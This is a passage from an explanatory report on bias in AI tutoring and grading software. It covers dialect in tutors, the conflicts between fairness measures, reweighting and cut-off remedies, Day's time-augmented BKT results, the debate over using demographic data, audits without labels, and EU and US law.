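A design that treats every student identically can still suit some students better than others. In a 2013 experiment by Samantha Finkelstein and colleagues, third graders who were native speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) worked on science with a computer character presented as a child in another place. The character used one of three dialect patterns. The children performed best in science when the character used features of AAVE throughout.

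A tutor that uses standard English with every student would pass a matched-profile audit, but the experiment suggests its identical replies might still put some Black children at a disadvantage. Income may matter too. A researcher in the field told The Hechinger Report that poor and working-class Black children tend to keep speaking the vernacular, while middle-class Black children more often learn to switch between it and standard English.

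The experiment measured performance after children had used the system, so it does not show that they remembered more science months later. It was part of a larger project in which researchers observed almost 50 classes to learn how children talk about science, according to a summary on the grants database Grantome. A company that skipped this work and gave every Black student a tutor that imitated the dialect could easily offend them, and would repeat the mistake of the chatbots that answered Hispanic students in Spanish.

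Such a tutor might also never reach a classroom. In *Investigating the Impact of Designing and Implementing Culturally Aligned Technological Systems*, Finkelstein warns that schools may resist technology that uses a stigmatized way of speaking, and proposes involving teachers in the design.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies, including those from 2026, traces a biased decision by tutoring software to a lasting loss of learning. The audits of mastery estimates measure errors but not what students later knew. The trials in Maryland, Sierra Leone, Maine and North Carolina measure results, but they compare having the software with not having it, so a gap that widened could come from the lessons, the devices, the teacher or the students' earlier schooling. The evidence on Wisconsin's dropout labels comes closest, because researchers could estimate the label's own effect on graduation,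 but the estimate was too uncertain to show whether the label helped or harmed anyone.

An experiment could test whether a tutor's inaccurate estimates lead students to stop practicing too early and learn less, without making the tutor worse for anyone. A company would randomly assign students to its existing model or to one with better estimates for a group that the existing model overrates, such as weaker readers. It would record who stopped practicing too early under each model, then give everyone the same test several months later. If weaker readers did better with the corrected model and other students did about the same, the old model's errors had reduced the weaker readers' learning.

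The main obstacle to detecting unequal learning is that the effect on any one student may be small. In Doroudi and Brunskill's simulation, slow learners failed to learn 5.5% of skills when the tutor used a single model for everyone, compared with 3.0% when it used the right parameters for them. These simulated students answered correctly 80% of the time when they had learned a skill and 20% when they hadn't, so the difference would lower their average test score by about 1.5 percentage points. If test scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a trial would need about 2,800 slow learners per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

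That is far more students than most education researchers can recruit, but MATHia and Eedi have both supplied researchers with data on larger numbers. Until someone runs such a trial, the size of the loss will remain unknown. It could range from negligible to a good part of a course for students whom the tutor misjudges on many skills.

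## Why is the bias hard to remove?

Developers can choose from many remedies for a gap between groups, but the usual ones have done little for tutoring software. The difficulty is partly mathematical, because when one group knows more than another, a model that treats them equally by one measure will usually treat them unequally by another. The model may also lack the information that would close the gap, and often nobody has recorded which students belong to which group.

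### Fairness measures conflict

Suppose 70 of 100 students in group A and 50 of 100 in group B have mastered a skill. In both groups, a tutor correctly passes 90% of the students who have the skill and wrongly passes 20% of those who don't, so it satisfies equalized odds.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Have the skill | 70 | 50 |
| Have it, and marked "mastered" | 63 | 45 |
| Lack it, but marked "mastered" | 6 | 10 |
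| All marked "mastered" | 69 | 55 |
| Share of those marks that are right | 91% | 82% |

A "mastered" mark is wrong twice as often in group B, simply because group B has more students whom the tutor could wrongly pass.

The developer could make the marks equally trustworthy by setting a stricter cut-off for group B. If the scores of students with and without the skill follow bell curves of equal width, and the cut-off is set so that 91% of group B's marks are right, only 74% of its students who have the skill would be marked. About 13 of those 50 students would then do needless practice, instead of 5, while six or seven fewer students would move on too early. The developer could instead aim for statistical parity by marking 69 students in each group, but at least 19 of those marked in group B would lack the skill.

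No clever choice of cut-off avoids this. Let p be the share of a group that has the skill, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate. The tutor marks a share pt + (1 − p)f of the group as having mastered the skill. If t and f are the same for both groups, the difference between the two shares is

(p_A − p_B)(t − f)

This is zero only if the base rates are equal or t equals f. If t equals f, the tutor passes students equally often whether or not they have the skill. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) also concludes that, when base rates are unequal, only random selection satisfies both measures.

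A similar conflict affects probabilities. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, asked for calibration in each group, and also for students with the skill to get the same average estimate in both groups, and likewise for students without it. Call these two averages y and x. Calibration makes a group's overall average estimate equal its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

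x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p)

The right side is 2.33 for group A and 1 for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means the tutor never makes a mistake.

Reporting only one measure can therefore hide what a remedy makes worse, as *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out. The mathematics does not determine which measure to give up. In a mastery decision, passing a student too early is probably the worse error, which is a reason to accept some needless practice in group B.

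A tutor can also ask another question before deciding, which an admissions office usually cannot. If a few more exercises raised the true-positive rate to 95% and cut the false-positive rate to 5%, the marks would be right 98% of the time in group A and 95% in group B. The gap would shrink from nine points to three, but everyone would have to do more practice.

### Changing the data, the training or the cut-off

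In reweighting, each training example usually gets the weight

w = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

In the example, 60% of the 200 students have the skill. Students in group B who have it get a weight of 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.25, or 1.2, and those who lack it get 0.8. The corresponding weights in group A are 0.86 and 1.33. In the weighted data, 60% of each group seems to have the skill.

Reweighting makes sense if the original difference came from prejudiced records or a lopsided sample. But if group B really knows less, the weights make the training data misrepresent the class. Reweighting had almost no effect in the audits of MATHia and Eedi, and results in other fields are mixed. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) reports that it made decision trees fairer but did not help a method that judges each case by its nearest neighbors. Reweighting can also lower accuracy, which is not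 necessarily bad when the recorded outcomes are biased.

Balancing the data can also make a system look fair when it is still biased. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the base rates were equal. The usual fairness measures then seemed to show parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

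Adversarial training is based on the assumption that a model relies on signals of group membership that it could do without. Suppose the training removed every difference between the groups in the model's internal signals, both overall and among students with the same outcome. If base rates differ, the algebra above implies that the signals must then look the same for students who have the skill and students who lack it. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves that such complete removal eliminates all predictive signal. Developers therefore have to leave some of the differences in place, but Dang and colleagues found no setting that narrowed the gap without a large loss of accuracy.

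Using a separate cut-off for each group changes the decision but not the model. This requires knowing each student's group when the decision is made, and it relies on the outcomes used to choose the cut-offs being correct. By design, students from different groups can also be treated differently for identical work. Dang and colleagues list separate cut-offs as a realistic option for tutoring software but did not test them.

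The closest evidence comes from dropout warning systems. A college that buys such a system usually cannot see or change the model, so it can only adjust the model's scores. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario, using a research model under the restrictions that a vendor's contract would impose. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. Two favored groups that were already advantaged, because the researchers' versions of them defined disadvantage by group size.

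McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for a dashboard that shows fairness measures converging while students face the same errors or worse ones. For an adviser, the important error is the model's failure to flag a struggling student. The model gave international students the highest predicted success rates, so an adviser could easily miss one who was failing. The study covered a single college, and a different adjustment might do better elsewhere. Baker, Hawn and Lee describe a Chilean university where fairness methods improved a dropout model that had worked less well for women. Gándara and colleagues also narrowed the gaps in their college predictions by building fairness into the training, though they did not close them.

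### Giving the model better information

If a tutor underestimates students' mathematics because they have trouble reading the problems, the natural remedy is to add reading to the model. In the earlier BKT example, a student's estimate for fractions fell from 0.69 to 0.30 after one wrong answer to a word problem. Suppose the model instead treats the word problem as requiring both fractions and reading, and gives this student a 40% chance of reading well enough. With the same slip, guess and learning rates, the estimate for fractions falls only to 0.63, while the estimate for reading falls from 0.40 to 0.21 before the model adjusts it for learning. The tutor could then read the next problem aloud.

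This remedy requires no demographic data. It would help a native speaker who reads badly and change nothing for an English learner who is already fluent. But the developer has to know which skill is missing and which exercises require it. The tutor also needs some exercises that test the skills separately, since word problems alone cannot show which one the student lacks. No published study seems to have tested whether this would narrow MATHia's gap for weaker readers.

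Barrett, Day and Gal (2024), in *Improving Model Fairness with Time-Augmented Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, added a different piece of information, the student's answer speed. They found that BKT was biased by income support and gender, and suspected that it wrongly counted hurried mistakes as a lack of knowledge. The method is easiest to follow in Day's earlier undergraduate thesis, *An exploration of bias and fairness in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (2023), though its figures may not match those in the published paper.

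The thesis used Eedi answers from 12- and 13-year-olds. Students eligible for income support gave about 32% of the answers that took less than a minute and 23% of the slower ones. The gap between them and other students in correct answers was also wider on fast answers. Day suggests these students have less time for homework and more interruptions, but the data contain no direct evidence of this.

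The new model multiplies the slip rate by 2.5 for answers given in under a minute, by 1.5 for those that took between one and two minutes, and by 0.5 for slower ones. With a slip rate of 0.15, a wrong answer would normally cut an estimate of 0.69 to 0.29. If the student took less than a minute, the slip rate becomes 0.375 and the estimate falls only to 0.51. (Both figures leave out the learning step.)

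To check for bias, Day looked at students who had answered 3, 5 or 10 questions in a row correctly. The ratio in the table is the average mastery estimate for those without income support divided by the average for those with it, so 1 means equal treatment. The error is the mean squared difference, across all students, between the estimate and whether the student met the standard.

| Correct answers in a row | Ratio, standard BKT | Ratio, with speed | Error, standard BKT | Error, with speed |
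|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.18 | 0.227 | 0.176 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.195 | 0.242 |

The ratio improved at every standard, but the error rose by almost a quarter at the strictest one. The new model gave higher estimates overall, which alone can improve the ratio. If two groups' estimates average 0.66 and 0.50, the ratio is 1.32, and adding 0.2 to every estimate lowers it to 1.23 without correcting any unfairness.

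Day's new model also differed from the standard one in two ways. It took answer speed into account, and it replaced separate parameters for each skill with averages across all skills. The switch to averages itself improved both accuracy and fairness, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from answer speed. The model may also discount the wrong mistakes. It treats a student who clicks quickly because they don't know the answer the same as one who knows it and is in a hurry, so the first student might stop practicing too early.

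Still, answer times are easy to record and, unlike a group label, provide information about the individual student. The idea is worth testing with times in seconds (Eedi recorded only minutes) and nothing else changed.

### Should a model know a student's race or income?

Deleting race, gender and income from the data is the simplest remedy, but proxies such as a postcode or an unusual surname may remain. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*, Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues distinguish a proxy from a mediating variable, which affects the outcome in its own right. For example, poverty may cause a student to miss school, but missing school makes rich students more likely to drop out too. A developer who deleted everything related to poverty would also delete absences, which are one of the best reasons to offer a student help.

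Student behavior and unfair discipline are hard to separate in suspension records. Suspensions reflect behavior that may well lead to dropout, but some administrators suspend Black students for behavior that gets white students a lighter punishment. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues would keep such a variable because a school can act on it. That is reasonable when the prediction leads to support, but in admissions the same variable would penalize a student twice for one unfair suspension.

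The main argument for including demographic data is accuracy. If discrimination leads to different outcomes for students with identical school records, a model without race cannot predict the difference. In a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, models predicted college grades substantially better with race than without it. But studies by Yu and colleagues in 2020 and 2021 found worse predictions in one case and no significant gain in the other. Those studies used many more variables about each student, which may have left race with little to add.

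Yu and colleagues nevertheless favor including such data, arguing that leaving it out can amount to a "colorblind" ideology that ignores structural racism. A model built only on grades, absences and behavior can make unequal results look like the students' own fault. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues reply that naming race as a risk factor can do the same, because a teacher may blame the student's culture and overlook what the school is doing.

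Their other objections to including race in the model are more practical. A counselor can do something about absences but not about a student's race. When the two are correlated, a model that includes race may give absences less weight and so hide the more useful warning. It may also keep rating students as at risk after a school has begun to help their group, because a student's recorded race stays the same. It may underestimate the risk for a wealthy white student with failing grades and many absences. Broad racial categories also create errors because they group students with very different needs. In Seattle, nearly 40% of students classed as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home.

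A more accurate model can reproduce prejudice. In 2013, Wolff and colleagues reported that an unnamed demographic variable improved their predictions of course grades. When asked after their talk, they said it was race. Among students with identical assignment grades and participation, those from a disadvantaged racial group got lower course grades. Unless something missing from the data, such as an exam, explains the difference, the model had learned the instructors' bias, and warning those instructors that the students were at risk would not have solved the problem.

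Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues conclude that developers should generally use demographic data to check models, not to make predictions. They see less danger where the stakes are low or the student makes the final choice. An example would be software that points first-generation students to colleges that have served such students well.

Their objections are strongest for a dashboard that gives a counselor reasons for each score. Many of them are weaker when a tutoring system sets a starting estimate of a student's skill with fractions, because nobody reads reasons for that estimate. But using the student's background also helps little there, because a few answers are soon more informative.

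### Remedies for chatbots

A company can remove names and profiles before a student's work reaches a chatbot, which should work well against the effects of explicit labels. But the student's own language remains, and it seems to affect grades more than a name does, so hiding identity probably leaves most of the grading bias in place.

Models often fail to follow instructions to ignore a student's background, as Jadhav and colleagues and UPchieve both found when they told graders what to disregard. More specific instructions may help. In one of the grading studies, a scoring guide seemed to cancel the effect of demographic details. Leaving out irrelevant details is simpler than telling the model to ignore them. Further training is not a reliable fix either. EduFair-Bench found that training for better teaching reduced some gaps and widened others.

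Teacher review fails when the bias is visible only by comparing outputs for different students, as with the behavior plans. Teachers may also share the software's biases. A company could run matched-profile audits to make these comparisons before each update, and publish the results.

A better kind of review already exists for essay scores. Baker, Hawn and Lee describe a procedure that the makers of the TOEFL adopted after the studies of e-rater. The program scores each essay, and a human rater also scores it rather than glancing at the program's answer. If the scores differ substantially, a second person rates the essay, and if the two people agree, the program's score does not count. But this procedure requires at least one full human rating per essay, so the software would save a teacher little work. The procedure also cannot detect a prejudice that the raters and the program share.

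Removing all personal information would also make the software worse for some students. A blind student needs graphs described, and a student who is learning English may need difficult words defined.

The best compromise is usually to describe the student's need and leave out the student's identity, as the Texas teacher does with her writing coach. "Define technical terms and keep sentences short" tells a model how to write without the label "English learner" or "Hispanic". A teacher can check such an instruction, and the student can outgrow it. Leaving out identity does not guarantee equal treatment, because teachers may underestimate some students' abilities and request simpler text for them. To find out whether they do, a school has to compare the requests by group, so it still needs the identity data it withheld from the model.

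### Audits without labels

Baker, Hawn and Lee note that detecting unequal performance only requires finding out which group each student belongs to and then checking the model for each group. The first step is often harder. Eedi has no income status for most of its students, and many companies never ask for such data.

Privacy rules protect students from real dangers, including leaks and misuse, but they also make bias harder to discover. In the United States, a researcher may need parents' consent to collect demographic data but no consent at all if the study leaves it out, so leaving it out is easier. Other rules may require a company to delete records before anyone knows whether the students passed or graduated. In some countries, the law makes it practically impossible to collect data on race.

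Companies have reasons not to check their products for bias, since a published flaw can attract competitors, journalists and lawsuits, and they have nothing to disclose if they never check.

Some researchers try to reduce bias without using demographic labels. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes FairWISA, which infers hidden groups from students' data and then retrains the model to treat them more equally. This may help when labels are unavailable, but confirming that it helped poor students, for example, requires knowing which students are poor. If the inferred groups match race or income, the method has also inferred information that students did not choose to reveal.

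Baker, Hawn and Lee propose that governments require the collection of identity data under strict security and give companies that follow the rules some protection from liability. Companies whose products exceed a certain size, perhaps 1,000 active users, would have to publish how well their models work for each group. Each region would set a minimum list of categories, so that a company could not report only the groups for which its product looks fair. The three researchers also want public money for research outside the United States and for auditing tools designed for school data, in which students are grouped by class and school. Sites that rate educational products, such as the What Works Clearinghouse, would report which students a product helps instead of giving a single overall rating.

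Mandatory publication seems the most useful of these ideas, because companies would no longer benefit from not checking for bias. But 1,000 users is too few for a reliable audit of small groups. If 10% of them belong to a minority, the audit has only 100 students from that group, and Borchers found that even a large difference in AUC is hard to detect with such an uneven split. Small companies would need to pool several years of data and report the uncertainty in their results, or their audits would produce false alarms and miss real bias.

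Schools could reduce the privacy risk by not sharing each student's race or income with the company. The company would instead send its predictions to the school, and the school would return only the error rates for each group.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes several educational uses of AI as high-risk. These include deciding on admission, evaluating learning outcomes (even when the results are used to guide further learning), assessing what level of education a student should get, and detecting cheating in tests. A tutor that estimates mastery to choose the next exercise seems to count as evaluating learning outcomes, though a chatbot that only explains a topic on request may not.

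The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data, examine it for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to correct them. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it. The Act does not specify whether to use equalized odds, calibration or statistical parity, so developers still have to choose and defend their choice. It addresses missing demographic labels by allowing developers to process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards.

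These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027. A ban that has applied since February 2, 2025 prohibits schools from using AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. It rules out most camera-based emotion detectors, but probably not those that rely on students' answers and hint requests.

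The United States has no comparable federal law on AI in schools, so general civil rights law applies. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, and Title IX forbids sex discrimination in federally funded education programs. Other laws require schools to accommodate disabled students and to help English learners take part in lessons, so a school can't make its software fair just by ignoring those needs.

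Biased models are hard to challenge under American law because they rarely involve intent. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2001, private individuals have been able to sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. Federal agencies could still act against practices with unjustified unequal effects, but an executive order of April 2025 told them to give such cases low priority, and the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI rules on unequal effects that December. The law also makes one technical remedy risky. Cut-offs that differ by race are meant to correct a model's errors, but they are deliberate different treatment, and a public school would need a compelling reason to use them.

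In November 2024 the Education Department's Office for Civil Rights published examples of AI use that could justify an investigation. In one, a school relies on an AI-text detector that wrongly flags non-native speakers more often than native speakers. The document created no new legal duties, and it predates the 2025 shift in enforcement.

Neither Title VI nor Title IX covers income. In Britain, as Day notes, the Equality Act 2010 does not protect economic status either. A company could therefore adjust a tutor for poorer students with less legal risk than for students of a particular race, but it has no comparable duty to check whether the tutor misjudges poorer students.
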